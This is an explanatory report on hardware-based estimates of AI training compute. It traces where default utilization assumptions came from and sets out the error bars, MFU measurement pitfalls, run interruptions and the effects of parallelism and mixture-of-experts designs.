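# Default utilization assumptions and error bars in hardware-based estimates of AI training compute

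## The hardware-based formula and what utilization measures

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. They write the very large totals in shorthand, so 4e25 means a 4 followed by 25 zeros. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 4e25 FLOP.

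People outside the AI companies want the number for several reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and in 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* singled out compute per model as the quantity most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Law has since come to depend on it too: the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP, and it puts extra duties on the model's provider. FLOP estimates also feed into estimates of money. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated the training cost of many OpenAI models from their FLOP, a standard assumption about utilization and a price per GPU-hour. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI training.)

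Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Erben and colleagues describe such reporting as unusual, although any major developer will keep careful internal accounts of something so expensive.

Estimators who know a model's architecture and the amount of training data can do an operation count. For a language model, the usual approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Each parameter takes about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes its prediction and about 4 more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the institute's database, recommends this method wherever the details are available, because it requires no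 guess about how much of their peak performance the chips reached.

A model's architecture and dataset size are often not available, since developers may regard them as trade secrets. Information about hardware is usually less sensitive, and researchers tend to mention it in passing to tell readers what it would take to repeat the work. The paper on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, said that training took between five and six days on two GPUs. This gives the chip-time, which is the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. For many models, chip-time is the best starting point an outsider has.

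### The formula

A hardware-based estimate turns chip-time into FLOP:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the training duration in seconds, and H is the theoretical peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilization, a unitless fraction between 0 and 1. Multiplying chips, seconds, and FLOP per second per chip gives FLOP. If a source reports GPU-days, that figure is already N × L with L in days, and multiplying it by 86,400 converts it to GPU-seconds.

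H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. It depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, so the estimator has to know or guess the format. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction, which data sheets count as two FLOP but some papers count as one operation. Mixing these conventions makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two, on top of any error in utilization.

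N × L × H is the maximum FLOP the chips could have done if they had all run at peak speed throughout. Utilization is the FLOP the training computation required, divided by that maximum. It is always well below 1, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

Rearranging the formula gives U = C / (N × L × H), so calculating a run's exact utilization requires already knowing its training compute. An outsider estimating that compute therefore has to take the utilization from the developer, from runs that look similar, or from a default.

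### Image GPT

OpenAI trained Image GPT to generate pictures pixel by pixel. *Image GPT*, the post introducing the model, acknowledges that the method requires a lot of compute. Training iGPT-L, a version with 1.4 billion parameters, took "roughly 2500 V100-days", compared with about 70 for a rival model of similar performance. The V100 was an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses this sentence as its example of a hardware-based estimate. Epoch AI could find no statement of the number format, and assumed the 16-bit format FP16 because a company was training a large model in 2020. In FP16 the V100 has a peak of 125 TFLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s). For utilization Epoch AI would by default have assumed 30 to 40 percent, and it took the lower end because the V100 reaches its full FP16 speed only under special conditions. The calculation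 is then:

2,500 V100-days × 86,400 s/day × 125e12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

The first three factors multiply to 2.7e22 FLOP, the most these chips could perform in that time. Multiplying by the assumed utilization, U, gives 5.4e21 FLOP at U = 0.2 and 1.35e22 FLOP at U = 0.5. Both values of U fall within the 20 to 60 percent range that Erben and colleagues give as usual for language models. The estimate is proportional to U, so a given percentage error in the default produces the same percentage error in the estimate, however accurate the other inputs are.

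Because the factors multiply, estimators state their errors as ratios. An estimate is within a factor of k if the true value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. If Image GPT's real utilization was between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chip-time and peak performance are right, then 8.1e21 FLOP is within a factor of 1.7 of the truth. Outsiders can't be certain of that range, so estimators usually attach a probability to it. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, a 90% interval of a factor of 3 around 8.1e21 runs from 2.7e21 to 2.4e22 FLOP. A factor of 3 is the tightest grade that Epoch AI uses in its database.

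### Model FLOP utilization

Engineers who run the training can measure utilization as they go. The standard measure is model FLOP utilization, or MFU, which Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, define for a single chip as

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP/s

For a whole cluster, the throughput and the peak are totals across all the chips. The FLOP per token come from counting only the operations the model itself needs, and chips often do more than that. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and MFU does not count the repeated work.

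MFU is also only as accurate as the operation count used to calculate it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the MFU reported by training software with readings from counters built into the chips, for 608 training jobs on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. The two averages were almost identical, at 25 percent, but the figures for individual jobs could differ widely. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54 percent, which would have made the job one of the most efficient in the fleet, while the counters gave 26 percent. The software had counted operations as if parts of the model worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed those lists to 512. Correcting the count lowered the MFU to 18 percent, so using the reported 54 percent in the formula would have overestimated the job's training compute about threefold.

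The 18 percent is still lower than the 26 percent from the counters. Some gap is normal because the counters count all the matrix arithmetic the chip does, including padding that the model does not need. In this formula, training compute means the arithmetic the model needs, so MFU is the closer match.

### The "GPU busy" percentage

Monitoring tools on GPU servers show a different percentage, which is usually, and confusingly, called "GPU utilization". According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), it is the share of a short sample period, at most one second, during which at least one program was executing on the GPU. A GPU that runs a program for the whole period therefore shows 100 percent, even if slow memory limits it to very little arithmetic.

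Enskat and Wiesner measured both MFU and the busy percentage while training small language models on one GPU at a time, using six types of GPU. When the GPU processed one text sequence per step, MFU was around 1 percent, but the busy percentage on the NVIDIA chips was 40 to 55. With 128 sequences per step, MFU rose to between 28 and 44 percent, and the busy percentage levelled off near 90. On an AMD chip, the busy percentage was 100 in every test. These were small single-chip experiments, so the exact numbers do not carry over to a large cluster, but the mismatch follows from the definitions and would appear there too. Using a busy percentage of 90 when the true utilization is 30 percent triples the compute estimate, so an outsider who finds a "GPU utilization" figure in a blog post or news story needs to check which quantity it is.

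### Training steps and the whole run

An accurate MFU can still be the wrong value for the formula, because engineers tend to quote it for steady running, while the published duration usually covers the whole run, including interruptions. Large runs stop often. When a chip fails, the software restarts from its last saved state and repeats the steps since then.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes utilization in unusual detail. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, a language model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. MFU was 21 percent in steady running. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times and typically took 34 minutes after a restart to return to 90 percent of its normal speed, which lowered average MFU over all executed steps to 18 percent. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps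 the final model kept, was 77 percent. The rest of the time went to failures, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for other purposes.

Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives a utilization of about 14 percent for the whole run. The published figures give a similar result, 13 percent. The operation count is 6 × 23.4e9 × 23.8e12, or 3.3e24 FLOP, and the ceiling for 21.9 days is 2.6e25 FLOP at the 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection AI takes as the peak of each GPU. At its steady speed, the cluster would have processed the training data in a little over 13 days.

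Beam may be an unfavourable case. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered MFU by only about 1 percent. Beam was interrupted less often, roughly every five hours, so recovery speed seems to matter more than the number of failures. Reflection AI's engineers raised goodput to 92 percent for the last fifth of the training steps, after fixing a series of infrastructure problems.

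In the formula, L and U must cover the same period. If Reflection AI had published only the chips and the 21.9 days, an outsider who assumed a utilization of 0.3 would have estimated 7.8e24 FLOP, about 2.3 times the operation count. Applying the company's steady MFU of 21 percent to all 21.9 days would have given a closer estimate, but still 1.6 times the operation count.

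## Where the 30 to 40 percent default came from

An outsider who assumed a utilization of 0.3 for Beam would have been following a convention that dates from 2018. In May of that year, OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which charted the compute behind well-known AI results since 2012. OpenAI's researchers could count operations for most papers, but for a sizeable minority they had only the number of GPUs and the training time, so they had to assume a utilization.

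OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" typically assumed 33 percent utilization for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs. It attributed these figures to the team's own experience and included no measurements to support them. When the team knew more about a run, because they had spoken to its author or because OpenAI had done the work, they used that information instead.

AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s each, so at 33 percent utilization the estimate is 5e17 FLOP. OpenAI published nine calculations of this kind. Eight use 33 percent, and the ninth, for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, uses 50 percent with no explanation. Six of the nine runs used 16 GPUs or fewer, and the largest used 800. The 33 percent figure therefore reflects training in the 2010s, on clusters much smaller than Beam's 6,144 GPUs.

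OpenAI warned that an estimate from GPU time, which assumed 33 percent utilization, could easily be wrong by a factor of 2, and occasionally by more. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Where it could also count operations, the two results often agreed well, which gave later estimators some reason to trust the 33 percent figure.

Ajeya Cotra used lower figures in a 2020 draft report forecasting when AI might transform the world. Epoch AI summarises her assumptions as 10 percent for someone who "doesn't optimize hard" and 25 percent for a large project whose engineers do try. Cotra presented both as subjective estimates, but her distinction is useful because it makes utilization depend on the engineers' effort as well as on the chips. Outsiders rarely know how much effort a team made, and on Cotra's numbers that difference in effort alone changes the compute estimate by a factor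 of 2.5.

### Epoch AI's recommendation in 2022

The range of 30 to 40 percent comes from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to estimating training compute. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn and three colleagues wrote it, drawing largely on OpenAI's method. They recommended 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. The figure for language models is lower because engineers have to spread a large model over many chips, which lose time exchanging data.

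Sevilla and colleagues listed nine pieces of evidence on utilization, six of them measurements. Hobbhahn had tested image classifiers on a single GPU. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) had reported speeds for several large models, including GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and GShard, a Google translation model. Deepak Narayanan and colleagues at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had studied how to train language models efficiently across many GPUs. Google had reported utilization rates for GSPMD, its software for dividing a model among chips, and for LaMDA, a conversational language model trained with GSPMD.

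The other three were judgments: OpenAI's 33 percent, Cotra's pair of figures, and a figure from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models. Biderman suggested that about 40 percent was achievable on NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

| Evidence | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers on one GPU | 30–75% | Measurement |
| GPT-3 | 25% | Measurement |
| GShard | 39% | Measurement |
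| Narayanan's language models | 43–52% | Measurement, by a team trying to maximise it |
| LaMDA | 56.5% | Measurement, as the developer reported it |
| GSPMD | Up to 62% | Measurement, as the developer reported it |
| Default from 2018 | 33% | Assumption from experience |
| Biderman | About 40% | Practitioner's judgment |
| Cotra | 10% or 25% | Subjective estimate |

OpenAI had assumed the 33 percent in the table four years earlier, so Epoch AI was partly supporting its new default with the old one. The five measurements of large models on many chips are stronger evidence. Their median is a little under 50 percent, and four of them are well above 30 percent.

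Epoch AI gave no calculation that leads from this evidence to 30 and 40 percent. It noted that Narayanan's team was trying to raise utilization, and that rates above 50 percent might have been hard to reach before 2021 for language models on many GPUs. It presumably chose a low number to suit teams that tried less hard. It also expected its figures to become outdated, because it saw evidence that utilization at the top companies was improving rapidly.

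The 25 percent entry for GPT-3 may be too high. Patterson and colleagues give the model's measured speed as 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, and this speed is about 20 percent of the 125 TFLOP/s FP16 peak that Epoch AI used for Image GPT. It is 25 percent only if the peak is roughly 100 TFLOP/s, a value that some estimators used for the V100 at the time. GShard's measured speed on Google's TPU v3 was 48.0 TFLOP/s per chip, which matches the 39 percent entry if the chip's peak is 123 TFLOP/s.

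Patterson and colleagues also published measurements that Epoch AI did not list. They trained two much smaller models, Transformer (Big) and Evolved Transformer (Medium), on eight chips each. On NVIDIA's P100, which has a peak of 19 TFLOP/s, the models ran at 6.7 and 4.7 TFLOP/s, or 35 and 25 percent utilization. On Google's TPU v2, which has a peak of 46 TFLOP/s, they ran at 28.8 and 24.0 TFLOP/s, or 63 and 52 percent. Utilization of the same models was roughly twice as high on the TPU v2 as on the P100, a much bigger difference than the gap between Epoch AI's two defaults.

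### Hobbhahn's single-GPU tests

Marius Hobbhahn ran the only experiment designed specifically to inform the default. He tested 13 standard image classifiers, including AlexNet and several versions of ResNet and VGG, all on Tesla P100 GPUs in Google Colab, an online service for running code. The inputs were 224-by-224-pixel images in ten classes. Some were random data, and others came from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

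Counting the FLOP that each network performed was difficult. Free software tools could count the operations in the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and their counts nearly always agreed. They could not count the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, so Hobbhahn used an NVIDIA profiler, a program that records what the chip does while it runs.

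The profiler recorded zero FLOP for some operations and counted others several times, including one operation in a VGG network that it counted 16 times. Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but could not restore the missing operations.

He then calculated utilization in four ways. One method took the forward-pass count from a separate tool and multiplied it by three to include the backward pass. The other three used the profiler's counts for a single image, for a batch of images and for a full pass through the data. Processing one image at a time used the chip much less efficiently. The methods other than the single-image one gave broadly similar results, with most networks between 0.3 and 0.75.

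The networks MobileNet and EfficientNet had estimated utilization rates of around 0.04 or lower. Hobbhahn called these values implausible. He thought the profiler had probably miscounted a type of layer called an inverted bottleneck.

That explanation seems incomplete, because he reported low values for both networks under all four methods, one of which took its operation count from a different tool. Engineers designed both networks to need very little arithmetic, so the GPU may really have spent most of its time moving data. If the low values are real, applying the 40 percent default to MobileNet would overestimate its training compute about tenfold.

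Hobbhahn wrote that he had never estimated FLOP before and might have made "rookie mistakes". He believed the training software had automatically switched to 16-bit numbers, and his figures are off by a factor of two if it had not. He also measured GPU computing time instead of total elapsed time, and he suspected that this hid some overhead.

The experiment loosely supports 40 percent as a default for small networks, since 40 percent falls towards the lower end of the measured range. It provides almost no evidence about language models trained on thousands of chips, because a single GPU never has to wait for data from other machines.

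### How the number spread

The 2021 LessWrong post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* argued that the growth in training compute that OpenAI had charted stopped soon after 2018. The writer estimated the training compute of AlphaStar, GShard, Meena, Image GPT, BigGAN and AlphaFold. The estimates assumed 33 percent utilization for all six systems, even though they do very different things and their developers used both GPUs and Google's TPUs.

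When a commenter asked for references, the writer had none to hand, but thought the 33 percent figure had appeared in some machine learning publications and seemed reasonable for all these projects. That spring, Patterson and colleagues published a measured speed for GShard that works out to 39 percent utilization, so 33 percent was about 15 percent too low in that case. The writer also made a slip in the Image GPT estimate, stating 33 percent utilization but publishing a result of 6.5e21 FLOP, which corresponds to 30 percent.

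An earlier calculation on the same forum had assumed 50 percent utilization for AlphaStar and reached 2.4e24 FLOP, about 12 times the later figure. The difference in utilization explains a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 8 comes from disagreement about how many copies of the system DeepMind trained, for how long and on how many chips. When those inputs are this uncertain, a poor default for utilization adds comparatively little error.

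Defaults of this kind were still in use in 2025. Dean (2025) wrote *Compute Forecast* as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. Dean assumes 40 percent utilization in a chart of global compute growth and 30 percent in a table of a leading company's annual compute budget. In a note, he uses 35 percent for pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of data, and 20 percent for post-training, the later stages that refine the model.

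Dean gives no source for any of the four. Elsewhere he relies on trends from Epoch AI, and he thanks Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2022 guide, so the 30 and 40 percent figures may well come from that guide. With the same chips, using 40 percent utilization instead of 30 would raise the leading company's 2026 compute in his table from 4e28 FLOP to about 5.3e28.

Dean expects post-training to take 40 percent of the company's training compute in 2024, 60 percent in 2026 and 95 percent by the end of 2027. Weighting his separate utilization figures for pre-training and post-training by those shares gives an average of 29 percent in 2024, 26 percent in 2026 and 21 percent at the end of 2027. These are guesses about a hypothetical company, but a default taken from pre-training could become too high as post-training grows.

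### Current practice

When a developer has not reported utilization, Epoch AI now estimates it from comparable models of a similar period instead of applying a fixed default. This is an improvement because the estimate can change as hardware and software change, but it still depends on some comparable developer having published a figure. The documentation for Epoch AI's database gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs.

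Erben and colleagues gave the European Commission's research service a wider range, 20 to 60 percent, but it is not independent evidence. They cite the 2022 Epoch AI guide for it, and Sevilla and Heim worked on both documents. The range does not appear in the guide, but it looks like a rounded version of the guide's measurements for large models, which run from 25 to 62 percent.

Erben and colleagues wanted developers to document the utilization they actually achieved, with logs covering the whole training period. A regulator could then use the 20 to 60 percent range to spot unusual declarations, and would not need it to estimate missing figures.

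In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, with an annex on estimating training compute. Two of the annex's worked examples assume 50 percent utilization without explanation. Both models, an image generator and a language model, have about one billion parameters, and according to Epoch AI's guide, smaller models tend to reach higher utilization. But using Epoch AI's 40 percent default for networks other than large language models would lower the image generator's estimate by a fifth. The Commission asks providers for their average utilization over the whole period in which they used the chips, and does not prescribe 50 percent as a default.

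The 2026 measurements are lower than most of these figures. The H100 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined averaged 25 percent, and Reflection AI reported 21 percent for Beam in steady running. These results don't support raising the default towards 50 percent, though they also don't show that 30 percent is wrong for any particular run.

### Which runs have a published utilization

Estimators need a default for runs whose developers did not report utilization, but the evidence for it comes from runs whose developers did. The two groups probably differ. A team that has spent months speeding up its training software has a high utilization figure to publish, while a team that has not tried may never have measured it. When Epoch AI's researchers asked a couple of PhD students about their training runs, most had made no active attempt to optimize them.

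Published figures are therefore likely to overstate the utilization of other runs, and a default that averaged them would make compute estimates too high. The 2022 evidence is thin but fits this. The work by Narayanan's team and GSPMD were both meant to speed up training, and their rates range from 43 to 62 percent. Patterson and colleagues were studying energy use, so they had less reason to look for efficient runs, and the figures from their work are 25 and 39 percent.

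Better evidence comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who read counters on the chips across a whole fleet, so their sample did not depend on anyone choosing to publish. Their average utilization of 25 percent is about half the median of the large-model measurements in Epoch AI's list. Selective publication may not explain the whole gap, because a fleet also runs small experiments that nobody bothers to optimize, and H100s have a much higher peak than the chips that Narayanan's team and Google used.

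The bias should be weaker for the very large runs that outsiders most want to estimate, because a company that uses thousands of GPUs for months can save a lot of money by raising utilization, whether or not it publishes the figure. Some companies with unusually efficient software may keep their results secret, which would push the bias the other way. But a large budget does not guarantee high utilization, as Beam shows.

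If the bias is real, its size depends on who trained the model. If an outsider applies the 30 percent default to a run that achieved the 10 percent Cotra assumed for teams that do not optimize hard, the estimate is three times the true value. If the run matched LaMDA's 56.5 percent, the estimate is a little over half the true value. With five measurements of large models, three of them from Google systems, nobody can say with much confidence how often each case occurs.

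Published rates also tend to describe steady running, so applying them to a run's full duration adds to the overestimate, as it would for Beam. Hobbhahn's figures have a similar problem because he timed only the GPU's own work.

Epoch AI's 30 percent is lower than most of the rates in its 2022 list, so it already allows somewhat for these effects, though Sevilla and his colleagues did not say how much of an allowance they intended. For a large run with a published duration and no other information, the evidence supports the low end of Epoch AI's current 30 to 50 percent range better than the high end.

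## How model size and parallelism change utilization

Epoch AI set its lower default for language models because it believed that utilization falls as models grow. The measurements only partly support this. A model's design and how engineers divide it among chips affect utilization more than its size does.

### What happens during a training step

In a training step, the chips process one batch of data and update the model's parameters once. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, write MFU in terms of a single step:

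MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per step) / (step time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

For a given model, batch and cluster, MFU depends only on step time, and doubling the step time halves MFU. That time goes to arithmetic, waiting for memory, communication between chips and idleness, with some overlap.

Chips do not reach their peak even on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's FLOP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering language models' training data, cites a practical maximum of 794.5 TFLOP/s for an H100, about 80 percent of its 989 TFLOP/s peak. Matrix multiplication also takes only about 70 percent of execution time for Llama 3 405B, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). If the chips ran at 80 percent of peak for 70 percent of the time, and did nothing that MFU counts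 the rest of the time, MFU would be 56 percent. That is only a rough ceiling, because the two figures come from different set-ups, but it explains why even well-tuned runs stay far below 100 percent.

Some operations, such as rescaling the values that pass between layers, move a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory. Larger batches help because the chip uses the parameters it has loaded on more data. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, raised the speed of a single GPU by up to 1.3 times by giving it more sequences at once. Enskat and Wiesner's single-GPU tests are a more extreme case of the same effect.

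Chips can do some of their communication while calculating, and engineers work hard to overlap the two. Reflection AI found that one rescaling program occupied so much of each GPU that the communication programs could not run alongside it. Replacing that program shortened Beam's pretraining steps by 10 percent.

A chip sits idle while it waits for another to finish, so a tiny delay on one chip can hold up thousands. Python, the language that controls most training software, occasionally pauses to clear unused memory. Reflection AI switched off these automatic pauses and made every chip's program clear its memory at the same moment, once every 50 steps.

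### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing the work. Each has its own pattern of communication and waiting.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The copies sum their gradients, which determine how the parameters change, once at the end of each step so that they all make the same update. The time this takes barely increases with the number of copies. But each copy has to fit in memory, and a batch of 1,536 sequences can't be split across more than 1,536 copies. Long before that limit, each copy has so little data to process that communication takes up a large share of the step.

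Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips calculate parts of the same multiplication. The chips then combine their partial results, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Narayanan and colleagues give the traffic per chip and layer as

8 × b × s × h × (t − 1)/t

where b is the number of sequences, s the tokens in each, h the quantity of numbers that represent one token inside the model, and t the number of chips sharing the layer. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens in a model as wide as GPT-3 (h = 12,288), split eight ways, each chip exchanges about 176 million numbers in every layer. Only the fast links inside a server can carry that much without long waits, so Narayanan and colleagues recommend tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in one server, which was eight in their cluster. Dividing more finely also leaves each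 chip with small matrices, which it multiplies less efficiently.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a block of consecutive layers. Chips send results only at the boundary between one block and the next, about 25 million numbers in each direction for the GPT-3-sized example, which slower links between servers can handle. But some chips sit idle for part of each step. Chips with later layers wait for data at the start, and wait again at the end while chips with earlier layers complete the backward pass.

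To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. Narayanan and colleagues calculate the idle time as a fraction of the time the step would ideally take:

idle fraction = (p − 1)/m

Pipeline parallelism adds idle time equal to (p − 1)/m of the ideal step time, where p is the number of pipeline stages and m is the number of microbatches. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, this fraction is 7/32, or 22 percent, so a step that would ideally take 100 seconds takes 122. A run that would otherwise reach an MFU of 40 percent gets 33 percent. With only 8 microbatches, the fraction is 7/8 and MFU drops to 21 percent.

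Engineers can also give each chip several separate blocks of layers instead of one. With v blocks per chip, the idle fraction becomes (p − 1)/(v × m), so two blocks per chip bring utilization from 33 percent back up to 36 percent, but the chips send v times as much data along the pipeline.

Chips in a long pipeline can sit idle for little of the time if the batch is large enough. Narayanan et al. trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, using 64 pipeline stages and a batch of 3,072 sequences. Each of the six copies of the model processed 512 sequences per step. If each microbatch was a single sequence, the idle fraction was 63/512, or 12 percent, before counting the reduction from giving each chip several blocks.

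Outsiders rarely learn how a developer combined these methods, but in Narayanan's experiments, poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism cut throughput by up to half, even with fast links between servers. A job can also run two to three times slower when a scheduler scatters it randomly across a 512-GPU cluster and congests the network, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source.

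### Recomputed activations

MFU excludes the arithmetic that chips repeat when a training program discards intermediate results, called activations, to save memory. A measure that Sarkar and colleagues call hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes it. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which makes MFU about three quarters of HFU.

The FLOP formula that Narayanan and colleagues used includes the repeated forward pass, so they reported what Sarkar and colleagues call HFU. In 2022, Epoch AI listed their utilization as 43 to 52 percent, which corresponds to an MFU of roughly 32 to 39 percent. If the other four large-model figures in Epoch AI's list count only the model's own arithmetic, this correction lowers the median of all the large-model figures from a little under 50 percent to 39 percent. Epoch AI's 30 percent default was therefore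 less cautious than it appeared from the list.

Reflection AI did not need recomputation when pretraining Beam, so Beam's steady MFU of 21 percent is low for other reasons. The company did use full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts.

### From tokens per second to MFU

Developers sometimes publish training speed in tokens per second, which an outsider can convert to MFU. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that 1,024 A100 GPUs could train a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens in 34 days. That is about 102,000 tokens per second. The model needs 6 × 175e9 = 1.05e12 FLOP per token, and the A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so

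MFU = (102,000 × 1.05e12) / (1,024 × 312e12) = 0.34

Narayanan et al. report a speed of 140 TFLOP/s per GPU for the same run, or 45 percent of peak. This figure includes full recomputation, which repeats the forward pass and accounts for about a quarter of the operations. Without the repeated work, utilization is about 34 percent. Using 45 percent to estimate training compute from chip-time would therefore give a result about a third too high.

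The formula of 6 FLOP per parameter leaves out some arithmetic in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. That arithmetic increases with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a fuller formula:

FLOP per token = 6 × (N − N_emb) + 12 × L × H × d × S

Training a transformer takes about 6(N − N_emb) + 12LHdS FLOP per token, where the second term is for attention. N is the number of parameters, and N_emb is the number in the embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors and needs almost no arithmetic. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, and S the sequence length. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the total is 57.9 billion FLOP per token, of which attention accounts for 12.9 billion, or 22 percent. If a developer reports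 15,000 tokens per second per GPU for this model on a chip with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 35 percent with the attention term and 27 percent without it. At 32,768 tokens per sequence, the attention term would be larger than the other term.

After pretraining Beam, Reflection AI trained it on longer texts in a stage it calls midtraining. The median MFU was 13.7 percent with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent with sequences of up to 512,000. Reflection AI leaves attention arithmetic out of its FLOP count. This omitted only about 2 percent of the FLOP in pretraining, because the model attended only within individual documents, but long documents presumably raise the share. Part of the drop from 21 percent to 7.7 percent may therefore come from the counting method. The company warns against reading such differences as differences in efficiency.

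In the hardware-based formula, it is safest to count FLOPs the same way for MFU and for training compute. If a developer's MFU leaves out attention, the FLOP total an outsider calculates from it will too.

### Adding chips to a model of fixed size

Narayanan and colleagues tested the effect of adding GPUs while keeping the model and batch size fixed. Using a GPT-3-sized model and a batch of 1,536 sequences, they compared ZeRO-3 with a combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. ZeRO-3 is a refinement of data parallelism that spreads one set of parameters across all the GPUs and gathers each layer when needed. The MFU figures below are three quarters of the published utilization because the published figures include recomputed work. Training times, in days, are estimates for 300 billion tokens.

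| A100 GPUs | ZeRO-3 alone: MFU | ZeRO-3 alone: days | Combined methods: MFU | Combined methods: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 35% | 90 | 37% | 84 |
| 768 | 21% | 74 | 36% | 43 |
| 1,536 | 11% | 74 | 34% | 23 |

With ZeRO-3 alone, doubling the cluster from 768 to 1,536 GPUs saved no time, because each GPU still had to gather all the parameters in every step but processed only one sequence instead of two. The combined methods lost just 3 percentage points of MFU as the cluster quadrupled.

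An outsider who knew only the chips and the duration could not tell these runs apart. Applying the 30 percent default to 1,536 A100s for 74 days gives 9.2e23 FLOP, about 2.9 times the operation count of 3.1e23. Using 23 days instead gives 2.9e23, within 10 percent of the operation count.

Speed per chip falls less as a cluster grows if the batch grows too. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 220 billion parameters on the Aurora supercomputer. When they went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (sections of Intel GPUs), a 32-fold increase, they kept about 90 percent of the original speed per tile. This is a ratio between two speeds and not an MFU, so their utilization may have been low at both sizes.

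### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. In Beam, about 95 percent of the parameters are inactive for any given token.

The chips still have to store all the parameters, so engineers need many chips to hold a model that gives each of them little arithmetic to do. They usually turn to expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. Each token then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. With experts spread over EP chips, NVIDIA puts the amount each chip sends, in each direction, at approximately

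T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP

where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, and h again the quantity of numbers per token. The total hardly grows once EP is large, but more and more of it moves over the slow links between servers. In models like DeepSeek-V3, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time if engineers do nothing to reduce it.

NVIDIA found other losses. Small experts mean small matrices, which use the chip poorly. Matrix multiplication took less than half of the execution time for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting tokens by expert added about 9 percent to the time per layer, even after optimization. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so some chips have to wait. The software also launches many small programs, each of which takes a fixed time to start, so the GPU can sit idle between them.

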